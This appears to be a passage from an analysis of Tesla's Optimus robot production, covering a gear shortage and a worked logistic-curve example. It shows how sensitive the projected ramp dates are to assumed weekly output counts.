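Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Musk, asked about the shortage of gears, said Tesla was inventing new ways to make them. He did not name any suppliers. Tesla could also use a different kind of gear in some joints, and reducer makers will expand if they expect orders on this scale. But new gear factories also take a long time to increase output.

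### A worked example of the ramp

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the logistic S-curve, r(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), with a ceiling K of 20,000 robots a week, fitted to two assumed points. The first is output of 300 a week in mid-August 2026, one reading of an unofficial count of "several hundred". The second is 1,000 a week at the end of December, roughly the target Tesla's managers reportedly wanted to reach.

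Define L = ln(K/r − 1), which measures how far output r still is from half the ceiling. L falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero at the halfway point, so

t₀ = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × L₂ / (L₁ − L₂)

L falls from 4.18 at 300 a week to 2.94 at 1,000 a week, a drop of 1.24 over the 19.7 weeks between the two dates. At that pace, the halfway point would come 19.7 × 2.94 / 1.24, or about 47, weeks after the end of December. That is late November 2027, in the middle of Musk's window, and output would then be 10,000 a week, comfortably "at scale".

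But "several hundred" could also mean 500 or 700.

| Output in mid-August 2026 | Output at the end of 2026 | Half of capacity | Output at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 a week | 1,000 a week | Late November 2027 | 11,700 a week |
| 500 a week | 1,000 a week | July 2028 | 5,200 a week |
| 700 a week | 1,000 a week | Late December 2029 | 2,500 a week |

A higher August count produces a later halfway point because the December figure is the same in every row. Starting higher therefore means slower growth between the two months, and the formula extends that slower growth for years. Changing the August count by 400 robots a week moves the halfway point by more than two years.

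The date also depends on the December figure. If output starts at 300 and rises to 1,200 in December instead of 1,000, it reaches half of capacity in September 2027. If it rises to only 800, the date moves to March 2028. A single late shipment of gears could easily change output in the last week of December by that much.

Early counts are also almost useless for estimating the ceiling. Suppose a shortage of reducers limits Fremont to 5,000 robots a week, and weekly output again rises from 300 in August to 1,000 in December. At the end of October, the low-ceiling curve gives 602 robots a week and the high-ceiling curve gives 590, a difference too small to detect amid normal weekly variation. By the end of 2027, the curves reach about 4,500 and 11,700 robots a week.

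Musk's estimate of "a year, maybe longer" looks optimistic compared with any of these curves. A logistic curve never quite reaches its ceiling, so 19,000 a week is a reasonable proxy for the full rate. Even in the fastest row of the table, output doesn't reach that level until October 2028. To reach it by late October 2027, Tesla would have to start 2027 by doubling output about every five weeks, compared with about every eleven weeks between August and December in the same example. Growth may jump once the automated line runs continuously and suppliers have finished their tools, which the smooth curve can't show.

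It is also unclear who would take the robots. Even in the slowest row, Tesla would build about 85,000 in 2027, several times the 10,000 to 20,000 that the Optimus Academy needs. In the fastest row, it would build about 260,000, nearly all before the first outside delivery and all with hands that Tesla expects to redesign. That is well over one robot for each of Tesla's roughly 150,000 employees, and at $20,000 apiece they would cost more than $5 billion to make.

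Tesla is therefore likely to limit production for much of 2027 while it waits for a better robot hand, so low weekly output next spring would not necessarily mean that the factory was in trouble.
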